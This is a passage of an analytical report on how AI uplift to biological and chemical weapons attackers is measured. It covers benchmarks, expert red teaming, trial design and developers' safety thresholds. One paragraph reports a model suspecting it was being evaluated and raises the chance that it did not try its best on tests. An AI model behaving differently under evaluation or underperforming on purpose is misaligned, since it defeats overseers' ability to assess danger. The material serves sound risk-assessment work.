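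The argument is sound if models can be ranked on a single scale of ability, but one result from the RNA task is a small exception. Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did, but it struggled to turn its predictions into new designs and did poorly on long, open-ended research tasks. The result comes from one part of one test, so it may be due to chance, and Anthropic was probably right that strength in prediction alone would not replace an expert.

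Still, comparing models by general ability would not have revealed the exception. Anthropic noticed the exception because it ran the specialized test on a small model as well as its largest ones.

### Automated tests of laboratory automation and design

ABC-Bench compares models directly with experts. Liu and colleagues required the biologists to have at least one year of experience in molecular biology and two years of Python programming. Each biologist had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. The scores below are out of 1, with partial credit.

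| Job | Biologists | Biologists' average | Range of models' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Problem related to screening DNA orders | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The range for the screening problem covers only four of the eight models. Of the other four, three refused every attempt and one refused more than 90% of attempts. Liu and colleagues excluded refusals from the averages, so the finding that every model beat the median biologist applies only to attempts that the models did not refuse.

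Beating the median biologist was also easier than it sounds, because the median score in both fragment design and the screening problem was close to zero. Liu and colleagues give each model's percentile among the biologists, and together with the averages these percentiles show roughly how the biologists' scores were spread. In fragment design, five of the 12 biologists must have scored about 0.75 or more. Those five account for nearly all of the group's average, so the other seven scored at or close to zero. A similar calculation for the screening problem puts seven of 13 biologists near zero.

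The format probably explains many of these failures. Biologists had to write code for jobs they would normally do by hand or with a dedicated design program, and several made programming errors. Before marking, Liu and colleagues corrected simple mistakes such as wrong indentation, but not errors in logic. They acknowledge that their experts may have been more capable than the results suggest, and recommend letting people use their usual tools in future.

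Even so, most models did about as well as the successful biologists on fragment design, and two averaged perfect scores on the robot job. ABC-Bench is good evidence that an agent can do certain computational jobs that many trained biologists cannot do in code. It is mainly relevant to risk from practitioners who understand the biology but lack the programming skills. An expert team probably includes someone who can do the two jobs that follow published methods, and a novice would still have to use the results in the lab. The screening problem is more relevant to experts because it has no published method.

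DRYLAB-Bench, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, comes closer to testing whether models can design something new. They wrote 30 scenarios in eight categories of risk, drawing on international guidelines and government policies. In each, a model receives a protein sequence and a harmful goal, then proposes changes to single amino acids, the units that make up proteins. The benchmark looks up each proposal among 187,695 published laboratory measurements, which the models are not allowed to see, so nobody has to make the proteins.

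Without tools, 21.4% of the designs fell among the riskiest tenth of measured changes, about twice the share expected from random choices. With design tools and several rounds of revision, the share rose to 23.5%. Wang and colleagues set the models to low reasoning effort where they could, so higher settings might have raised the scores. Some scores could also be too high, because the measurements are public and a model may have seen them in training.

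The benchmark comes closest to testing the step where an expert team might get stuck, but its main results include no human comparison group. A model that does twice as well as chance could still be worse than a competent protein scientist. The scenarios also cover only proteins that somebody has already measured, so an expert could look up the answers. A model would be more useful on proteins without measurements, but the benchmark can't check its answers there. Changing a single amino acid is also only a small part of designing a new agent.

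For now, ABC-Bench includes an expert comparison, but on tasks that are mostly routine for experts, while DRYLAB-Bench has less routine tasks but no expert comparison. Neither benchmark alone can show whether a model would remove an expert team's bottleneck.

### Why the evidence on experts is thin

Part of the difficulty is that experts differ so much from one another. If ABC-Bench had tested only two biologists on fragment design, both could easily have scored zero or both above 0.75, and the "expert level" would have been different. Liu and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of an expert. They chose biologists who could program, and another choice would have set a different standard.

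Motivation also affects the standard. Liu and colleagues paid $200 per job, or $40 an hour for someone who used all five hours, and required only reasonable effort. Specialists who combine biology with machine learning can earn several times as much. The people whose skills would matter most to a weapons program may be the least likely to take such a test, and those who do may not try their hardest.

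Expert red teaming depends on even fewer people, and their judgments are partly subjective. Two virologists can read the same answer and disagree about whether it would save a competent team a month or no time. A specialist may also know too much to notice which parts of an answer would be new to a colleague from a neighboring field. Evaluators can ask several experts to grade the same work independently, but this requires more experts.

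Anterola and colleagues found a lack of tests for the late steps. This gap matters most for experts, because scale-up is likely one of their bottlenecks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests. Four cover protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge of biological risk, and the other four cover protein function and virus behavior. This suite balances the tiers better than knowledge questions alone would, but none of its tests has anyone produce a material at scale, and no public test of real scale-up exists.

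The models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. There is no sign that the model deliberately did badly on the biology tests, but using them to rule out a dangerous capability means assuming that it did its best.

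### An outside review of Mythos 5.1

Outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but they criticized how well the evidence supported that conclusion. Anthropic relied mostly on the model's failures in red teaming, where it gave poor strategic advice, weak ideas and badly calibrated technical guidance. The reviewers noted that these exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

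Groups this small can't rule out that a model would be very helpful to a sizeable share of experts. If none of ten experts found a model very helpful, up to 26% of similar experts still might, using a 95% confidence limit. For three experts, the limit is 63%. These figures treat the experts as a random sample, which they are not. Each expert may also have tried many questions, and a long series of failures across several topics is better evidence than the number of experts suggests. But having so few experts still limits what anyone can conclude about experts in general.

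The reviewers also questioned the comparison between people and the model on the RNA task. Anthropic told its human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had two hours to run tools, access to a graphics processor and a limit of one million tokens. The reviewers valued the tokens at $50 and the time of a specialist in machine learning and biology at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources.

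Comparing the two budgets by cost is debatable, because they were nearly equal in hours and a model can try far more ideas in two hours than a person can. Counting only wages and token prices, the gap would be six- to fifteen-fold, so the reviewers' estimate already makes some allowance for the model's other resources. But to rule out a dangerous capability, Anthropic needs to know whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out, regardless of whether the budgets were equal, because an attacker would keep paying for tokens as long as they helped. To find out, the reviewers recommended that Anthropic give the model more computing power or publish scores at several budgets.

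The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of an outside check. Anthropic had given outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as a model acting on its own, but had published no such assessment for chemical and biological risk. The reviewers argued that this mattered more than usual because so much depended on expert opinions that the public could not see. They suggested letting an outside body read the unpublished results, ask questions and publish its own conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

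The reviewers worked from what Anthropic had published, so any error in the underlying grading would have misled them too. Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore weaker support than it might appear. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security lists three outside testers: AISI, a group called Frontier Design, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's published findings concern AI research and development, so its involvement does not address the reviewers' complaint about biology.

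The reviewers also warned that slow exercises with human graders may not keep up with faster model releases. At the time, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since the RNA task in May. More automated tests would save time, but each would first have to be validated against experts, which would require the same few people.

### Comparing each expert with themselves

A crossover trial would get more information from a small number of experts. When separate groups work with and without the model, differences between people can hide its effect. In a crossover trial, each person does one task with the model and a similar task without it, in random order, and researchers compare that person's two scores. Medical researchers have long used this design to compare treatments for stable conditions.

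Its advantage depends on how consistent people are. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores, d the average gain that the researchers want to detect, and r the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual level of significance, the total number of people needed is approximately:

Separate groups: N = 4σ² × 2.8² / d²

Crossover: N = 2σ²(1 − r) × 2.8² / d²

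The biologists' scores on ABC-Bench's fragment design had a standard deviation of about 0.42. With that much variation, a trial with separate groups would need about 138 experts to detect a gain of 0.2. A crossover trial would need 28 if the correlation between each expert's two scores (r) were 0.6, or 48 if it were 0.3. With 16 people, the number in each of Anthropic's scenarios for Mythos 5.2, a trial with separate groups could reliably detect only gains of about 0.59 or more, while a crossover trial with r at 0.6 could detect a gain of 0.26.

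The main risk is that the first task affects performance on the second. An expert who learns a useful method from the model can still use it on a later unaided task, which raises the unaided score and makes the model look less helpful. Giving everyone the unaided task first would avoid this, but then researchers could not separate the effect of the model from practice and fatigue, a problem that also applies to the revised plans in Gupta and colleagues' trial. Random order balances practice and fatigue but not what people learn from the model, so the tasks should differ enough that an answer to one does not help much with the other.

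The two tasks also have to be equally difficult, or the researchers must swap them so that each appears equally often with and without the model. Zhang and colleagues had ten novices switch between conditions in a similar way. This design takes more preparation with experts, because few people can write two different but equally hard problems at the limit of a specialty. Each participant also has to give twice as much time, though the total time is still lower. In the example with r at 0.6, 28 people would do 56 tasks, compared with 138 tasks in a trial with separate groups.

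A crossover trial would not make the participants more representative or the grading less subjective, although graders could mark the work without knowing whether the person had used the model. It would also lose much of its advantage on tasks that nobody can finish without the model. Most participants in the Mythos 5.2 scenarios said that they could not have done the work in the time without it. If they were right, nearly all the unaided scores would be close to zero and would do little to predict each person's score with the model. The design works best on tasks where experts sometimes succeed without the model, so researchers would have to allow more time or choose a smaller problem.

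## How safety frameworks set thresholds for different attackers

Trials can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but AI developers still have to decide how much help is too much. They do this in safety frameworks, published policies that define capability thresholds and the protective measures a model needs once it reaches one. For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold for helping people with basic training and a higher one for help developing new weapons. Google DeepMind has a single threshold with a warning point below it.

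### The wording in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls its two thresholds High and Critical. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the two thresholds that Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Attacker | Weapon | Help that counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threat | Meaningful assistance that enables the novice to create it | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
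| OpenAI Critical, by helping an expert | Expert | Highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank as most serious | Enables the expert to develop it | Not stated |
| OpenAI Critical, by automation | Nobody with particular skills | Regulated or new biological threat | The model, with tools and equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | Not stated |
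| Anthropic CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Existing type of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Significant help to make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programs | New weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | Substitutes for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to deployment | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

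The wording of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the existing framework to classify the company's new model, Astra.

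Google DeepMind defines the attacker by resources instead of training, although resources are an imperfect guide to skill. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The definition does not distinguish between existing and new weapons. Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold to flag models that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

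None of these definitions specifies what share of attackers must succeed, or by how much their chances must rise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's High threshold, which doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. A trial with 153 people, like Hong and colleagues', could not detect the capability if one novice in 10,000 is enough. If most novices must succeed, the result of that trial was far below the threshold, since only 5% of the participants with a model finished the core tasks.

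Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked for an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of writing pass-or-fail tests into its policy. It reasoned that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Evaluators can therefore replace a test that is no longer useful, but outsiders cannot tell beforehand which result would count as crossing the threshold.

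With a fixed baseline, developers can detect small gains that add up across releases. If they compared each model only with the previous one, five releases that each raised an attacker's chance of success by half would together raise it about 7.6-fold, though no single increase would look dramatic. But nobody can now recruit a control group limited to the tools of 2021. Hong and colleagues compared models with the internet of 2025, so OpenAI would have to estimate how much the internet had improved since 2021 before applying such a result to its High threshold. Anthropic's 2023 baseline is somewhat easier to recreate because a control group could use an old model.

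OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons, on the grounds that biological threats are potentially more severe. It therefore uses one suite for two kinds of weapon as well as several kinds of attacker. Aum Shinrikyo's success with a chemical weapon but not a biological one is a reason for caution, because a model that can't give a practitioner enough help to make a biological weapon might still give enough help to make a chemical one.

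### An expert with a known weapon, or a novice with a new one

OpenAI and Anthropic each pair a lower threshold with a higher one that involves both a more skilled attacker and a new weapon. These thresholds directly specify only two of the four possible combinations of attacker skill and weapon novelty.

| | Known weapon | New weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training | High, CB-1 | No threshold of its own |
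| Expert training | No threshold of its own | Critical, CB-2 |

OpenAI's automation clause partly fills both gaps, because a model that could make a regulated or new agent without human help would be rated Critical regardless of who used it. However, that condition is very demanding and does not cover chemical weapons.

A novice attempting a new weapon is the less worrying gap. If a model could enable a novice to make a new weapon, a well-resourced team could do at least as much with it, so the model would almost certainly meet the higher threshold too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considered this case under novel weapons and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not give novices enough help.

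No such argument covers an expert making a known weapon. A model could help an expert team a great deal with an existing weapon, but be little use to novices, who cannot do the laboratory work, and poor at inventing anything. It would cross neither threshold. Yet much of the history of biological weapons involves experts making known weapons. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters (if the FBI was right), and the staff of the Soviet plant in Kazakhstan all had training and worked with agents or designs that others had already developed.

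Tests for help with new weapons can miss the help a model gives experts in copying existing ones. Mythos 5.2's poor judgment of which ideas are new is evidence that it doesn't reach the CB-2 threshold, but this weakness would hardly matter to experts copying an existing weapon.

Safeguards apply to more people than the thresholds describe. Once Anthropic treats a model as having reached CB-1, its filters apply to experts as well as novices, except for trusted users with an exemption. But for CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers show only that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The higher thresholds are the only ones for which it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers could not reliably get past. An expert team seeking a known weapon would therefore face protections intended for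 weaker attackers.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to give the public high-level insights that support expert understanding, while withholding the detail a novice would need for misuse. This leaves a similar gap, because an expert may need only the insights. OpenAI also monitors its products for suspicious biological activity, which could catch an expert whose questions were individually harmless.

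In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Such cases do not show how much the models helped, but they are a reason not to treat the trained user with a known weapon as purely hypothetical.

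### Both attackers in one threshold

A single threshold can also cover both kinds of attacker. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework, apparently Microsoft's, whose Critical level includes an expert who makes a new weapon and a low-skilled person who makes a known one. The company screens models for this level with benchmarks of general ability.

One threshold can reasonably cover both novices and experts. A model that helped either would be Critical, so a low score for one could not cancel a high score for the other, as it can in an average. The screen is weaker because it works only if help to novices and help to experts both rise with general ability. The correlations that Ren and colleagues found give that assumption some support for ordinary language models, but much less for a model that a developer has trained heavily on biological data.

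A shared label also gives safeguard designers less information than two separate verdicts would. Withholding step-by-step instructions may be enough to stop a novice, but a well-funded team might steal the model or spend weeks looking for a way past its filters. The company therefore needs to know which of the two it is defending against.

### How Anthropic revised CB-2

Anthropic has changed the attacker in its higher threshold more than once. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially improve what moderately resourced state programs could develop, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, its risk report described the threat as moderately resourced attackers, including expert-backed teams, who make and use new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

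Version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on May 26, 2026, changed "significantly help" to "functionally substitute," as The Next Web reported. Under the new text, a model substitutes for scarce expertise if it would let a well-resourced team do everything from designing an agent to deploying it, which would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Anthropic's stated reason for the revision was that it would "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision when it released Claude Opus 4.8.

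The difference mattered within three months. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's next risk report, published on August 14, acknowledged that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. They would probably have met the old one, since giving attackers significant uplift means, on a plain reading, significantly helping them.

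The revision probably did not change the verdict on models that Anthropic had already assessed. In February, under the old wording, the company judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors making new weapons. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in this area. Mythos 5 is the first model whose verdict the revision plausibly changed. Anthropic placed it below CB-2 in June, even though it expected that the model, without safeguards, would significantly help well-resourced attackers.

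### The case for the new wording

"Significantly help" is a poor definition of a dangerous capability because so much counts as help. A model that summarizes papers well saves an expert team many hours but barely raises the team's chance of success. The revised threshold is based on whether a model makes up for a shortage of people with rare expertise, which Anthropic believes is what currently limits attackers. If Anthropic is right, the revised threshold tracks the actual risk more closely.

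The new definition is also more specific. It describes the team and its budget, sets 2023 as the baseline, and gives an expert panel a question it can at least discuss: whether the team would still need to recruit a specialist. In one respect, the change made the threshold easier to reach. The February report described harm far beyond COVID-19, whereas the current policy includes weapons with consequences comparable to it.

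Crossing CB-2 would have smaller consequences than the threshold's name suggests. Anthropic plans to respond by extending protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon, and sharing recommendations with policymakers. It says it cannot commit on its own to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's framework is stricter on paper. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

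### The case against it

A model can add a great deal of risk without replacing a specialist. In the earlier example with invented numbers, Model Y raised an expert team's chance of success at the design step tenfold, to 0.2. If recruiting a leading specialist would have raised that chance to 0.8, the model would be a poor substitute, and an evaluator could fairly place it below the new threshold despite the tenfold increase.

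The wording is also poorly suited to attackers who already employ the specialists. A state program with several world-leading scientists doesn't need a model to substitute for them, but it might finish years earlier if a model let each of them test more designs. The March 2025 threshold explicitly addressed state programs. The current policy mentions attackers backed by top-tier states only in connection with automated research, where the threshold is a model's ability to replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of leading researchers.

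A threshold that requires the whole path, from design to deployment, makes it easier to defend a finding that a model has not crossed it. Nobody can ethically test that path, so the evidence that a model has crossed the threshold will always be incomplete, and an evaluator who wants to conclude that it hasn't can point to a single doubtful step. However, the threshold is defined by what a team could do using the model, not by what the model could do alone. A weakness at a step the team can manage itself should therefore not count, and how lenient the threshold is depends on whether evaluators apply it that way.

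The timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic raised the required degree of help three months after saying in February that it was becoming harder to rule out CB-2 confidently. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and warned that outsiders cannot tell sensible adaptation from lowered standards unless companies publish and explain their changes. Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies, at 34%, and publishes a change log, but one phrase is little explanation for a change that probably altered a verdict.

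Anthropic could have avoided most of this criticism by keeping both definitions. Significant help to expert-backed teams could have remained a lower threshold with its own safeguards, and substituting for a specialist could have been a higher one. Although the new wording probably better describes a model that transforms what a team can do, it is a worse guide to when developers should start to worry about experts. Anthropic has had no formal threshold for that point since May.

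### Where current models stand

Marshall and colleagues summarize the classifications the three companies had published by mid-2026. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 to be below CB-2, but gave it protections equivalent to those for CB-1 because it could plausibly help people with basic training make existing kinds of weapons. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical capability level, though Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold. The company took precautions with both models.

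Anthropic has also kept its newer models, including Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. OpenAI treats Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which does not mean that the model can help experts develop new biological weapons.

The companies set different thresholds, so these verdicts do not rank their models by danger. Google DeepMind's level requires added harm on a severe scale, while OpenAI's High requires only assistance that enables a novice to create a known threat. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be as helpful to a novice as GPT-5.5 and still fall below Google DeepMind's level. Companies also differ in how much evidence they want before they act. When Anthropic first activated its stronger protections, for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but it had not established that it had.

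Public statements made for other purposes can make the thresholds even less clear. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had shown capabilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic does not say in the quoted passage whether those people are novices or experts, and companies have legal reasons to disclose risks broadly in such filings. The statement is consistent with a model above CB-1 and below CB-2.

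### Warning levels between the thresholds

Many recent models therefore fall between a threshold that their developers treat as crossed and a much higher one, and developers largely decide for themselves what to do in that range. Anthropic added protections against new weapons to Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. This was cautious, but no published rule required it, and a company under more commercial pressure could choose otherwise.

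One proposal would keep the existing thresholds and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much time experts save in a trial or how often they have to correct the model. Each step of an attack could have its own levels, perhaps with separate ones for knowledge and practical execution. The developer would announce in advance which results would trigger which safeguards.

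For example, a warning level could be set at ten working days saved, as estimated by graders. This would have required extra safeguards for Mythos 5.2 but not for Opus 5.5, even though neither model produced plans that graders thought likely to succeed. Under CB-2 alone, the low feasibility scores helped justify a verdict of "not crossed". With a warning level, partial evidence would be a reason for caution, and the developer would have to explain a decision not to act.

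The main objection is that the steps that are easy to measure may not be the ones that limit attackers. Saving an attacker ten days of reading could trigger a warning even if the chance of a successful attack stayed almost the same. The new CB-2 wording is meant to correct this problem. A warning level is most useful when it measures progress at a likely bottleneck, but those steps have the fewest tests.

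More levels also mean more false alarms. If a developer had ten independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of going off by mistake, at least one would go off by mistake in about 40% of releases. Unnecessary safeguards hinder legitimate scientists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to curb false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. A developer could reduce the harm from false alarms by responding to the first warning level with closer monitoring or a larger trial, and blocking answers only at a later level.

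Anthropic's original policy included a fixed sixfold buffer, meant to ensure that tests would give warning well before further scaling took a model to a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the figure with informal estimates, because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The same difficulty would affect warning levels, since nobody knows how many days saved correspond to a given rise in the chance of an attack.

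A rough level can still be useful if crossing it leads to a modest response. Google DeepMind already has an alert threshold of this kind, although it is set to give warning of a single critical level and does not distinguish novices from experts. Anthropic's current policy suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible for automated research, but it makes no such suggestion for biological weapons. A company could rewrite a warning level as easily as Anthropic rewrote CB-2. Committing to a level in advance would therefore mean little unless the company had to publish its reasons for any change before the change took effect, and report how its current models would have fared under the old level.

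## How evaluators build tests for more than one tier

Separate thresholds for novices and experts are of little use unless evaluators can measure how much a model helps each group. Several research teams now describe the attacker before they choose their tests, but they tend to leave the attacker out when they report results.

The most detailed example is the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which the consultancy Nemesys Insights built with Frontier Design Group. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), the first of three papers, argues that earlier benchmarks ignore differences between attackers and that WMDP concentrates on sophisticated threats. A state that wants to modify an organism already knows a great deal and would ask a model about cutting-edge techniques. A small cell of extremists would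 choose a simpler agent and ask basic questions about obtaining or producing it. The cell becomes dangerous if a model helps it get any weapon, while the state might gain more from help with industrial production or new agents.

### From steps to questions

Ackerman and colleagues started from the attack rather than a list of biology topics. With ten biosecurity experts, they divided a generic attack with bacteria into nine categories, such as acquisition, production and avoiding detection, and then into 27 smaller elements. The experts listed 117 tasks across these elements. They labeled each task as essential or merely useful, and as technical, operational or both. They also estimated how much AI could help with each task and noted whether the task depended on the biological agent, the objective or the route to the weapon. None of these labels shows what kind of attacker would need help,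 although the public outline marks scale-up as especially important for state programs.

Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while doing the tasks. At least three people, including at least one expert, worked on every task, and five worked on the tasks where AI seemed likely to help most. The researchers dropped questions that made no sense or were easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

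In the second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the final test from this structure. They collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from web-based prompt writing, red teaming and existing benchmarks, then cut them to 1,010. They list three properties that the procedure is meant to ensure: each prompt would give the user uplift if answered well, is directly relevant to biosecurity threats, and fits into the larger structure. They do not list a balance between the needs of novices and experts.

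### Two models with misleading totals

Ackerman and colleagues show what a total score can miss by imagining two models that take a 100-question test. One answers 40 correctly and the other 50, so the second looks more dangerous. They then sort the questions into ten groups of ten, each for a different measure of risk, such as potential damage or novelty. The first model gets four questions right in every group, while the second gets every question right in five groups and none right in the other five.

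These groups represent measures of risk, not attackers or steps in an attack. But suppose each group were a step, and a model's share of correct answers were the chance of completing that step with its help. Someone who needed help at all ten steps would have about a one in 10,000 chance of success with the first model and no chance with the second. An expert team that could already do the five steps at which the second model fails would be certain to succeed with the second model, but would have only about a one in 100 chance with the first. A total score can't show which model is more dangerous, because that depends on the attacker.

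### What the pilot reported

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the finished test on one openly available model, which they do not name. After the team took steps to reduce refusals, the model refused about 8% of the prompts. Fifteen experts in biology, biosecurity or covert operations rated the answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept them, and how hazardous they would be if published. For the three scales below, the team set a cautious threshold at 6 out of 10 and a more tolerant one at 8.

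| Measure | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three at once | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The team concluded that the model posed relatively low risk and gave it an overall grade of B+ at the cautious threshold and A- at the tolerant one. They broke the results down by the nine categories and by four reasons for including a prompt, but not by type of attacker.

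The categories gave fairly similar results. At the cautious threshold, the share of answers that were high on all three measures ranged from zero for avoiding detection to 16% for weaponization, and the categories at the extremes contain relatively few prompts. This is some evidence that one score could describe this model across the steps of an attack, but not that the same answers would be equally useful to different people.

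The rating scales make that second question hard to answer. On the hazard scale, a score of 8 means that an answer would cause harm if shown to a group such as "experts or rank amateurs", so the score does not show which of the two would benefit. The acceptance score is meant to describe a general user, but the question on the form was whether the raters would accept the answer themselves, and an expert might reject an answer that a novice would trust.

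An expert can often fill the gaps in an accurate but incomplete answer, while a novice may be unable to use it. If experts needed only accuracy and novices also needed completeness, this model's scores on the two measures would make it look considerably more helpful to experts than to novices. The pilot cannot confirm this difference, because an accurate answer may tell an expert nothing new.

The overall grade is less reliable than the separate scores. It matches the published conversion table only if the columns for the two thresholds are swapped. With the columns as labeled, the cautious grade would be about a C instead of a B+. A looser measure, which counts an answer if it is hazardous or if it is both accurate and complete, is also inconsistent. The team reports that 47.6% of all answers met this test at the cautious threshold, but that more than 75% did in every category, which is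 impossible if both calculations used the same definition. These may be labeling or calculation errors. But even a correct grade would average three summaries of the same answers into one letter, so it could hide the same kind of difference as the totals of 40 and 50.

### Can non-experts stand in for novices?

Ackerman and colleagues represented less capable attackers mainly by having non-experts write questions. This probably makes the questions more realistic, because a specialist's question already contains the right technical terms. However, questions written by non-experts are not enough on their own to represent the points at which a novice gets stuck.

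The non-expert writers were unusual novices. Ackerman and colleagues describe them as competent graduate students, or people of similar ability, with little or no technical background in biology. Their examples include a doctoral candidate in criminology and terrorism and a master's student in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. The team reasoned that people who study terrorists can imitate how they think. That is plausible for choosing a target or avoiding the police, but less so for trying to understand a failed experiment.

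These writers also had help that a novice would lack. Experts had already listed the tasks for them to write questions about, and some tasks came with hints about what they involved. The outline includes an element for acquiring knowledge and expertise, where many novices would get stuck first, but that element has no tasks of its own. This may be because every question in the test is already a request for knowledge.

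Filtering out easy questions creates another problem, because "easy" depends on who is searching. A researcher may find an answer in minutes that a novice could not find or could not understand. The filter may have removed questions about some of the basic explanations that novices need most. Keeping every basic question would also be a mistake, since many do have simple answers online. Ackerman and colleagues could have asked novices to search and kept the questions the novices could not answer.

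People writing questions at a desk also cannot anticipate everything that would go wrong in a laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants ordered the wrong pieces of DNA because they did not recognize the models' errors, and someone who doesn't know an answer is wrong won't write a question about it. Finally, experts graded the answers in the pilot, and their judgment that an answer is complete does not show that a beginner could follow it.

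Red teaming may have reduced some of these problems. The team planned a simulation in which people with different technical and operational skills would play attackers, who would have to decide for themselves what to ask next. It would also be simple to record whether an expert or a non-expert wrote each question and to report separate scores. That would show whether the model answers basic questions better than advanced ones, though only a trial with novices could show whether they can use the answers. Ackerman and colleagues consider benchmarks insufficient and recommend combining them with red teaming.

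### Choosing tests by whom they would help

Shanghai AI Lab did the opposite, starting with existing judgments about attackers from the table by Rose and colleagues. This gives each test a stated purpose. For example, an evaluator who includes a test of laboratory troubleshooting can explain that novices and small groups stand to gain from help with it, and can drop the test if later trials show that they don't.

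Besides identifying the right attacker, the method needs a good test for each capability, so Shanghai AI Lab had to leave out the areas without standard benchmarks. The lab also acknowledged that multiple-choice tests represent real threats poorly, because attackers face open-ended problems. It noted that GPT-4 had answered 60 to 75% of WMDP questions correctly, while earlier trials of various models had found no significant uplift compared with the internet alone.

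The lab also tied its conclusions less closely to attackers. When most models passed one of its thresholds, the lab concluded that access to dual-use biological knowledge was widespread. That conclusion describes what the models can do, but the reader still has to work out which attackers would benefit.

### Profiling the attacker before release

Zhang's taxonomy describes the attacker much more exactly. A complete profile assigns the attacker one level on each of six attributes. Infrastructure has four levels, and the other attributes have five. The levels for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and those for time from under a day to more than six months.

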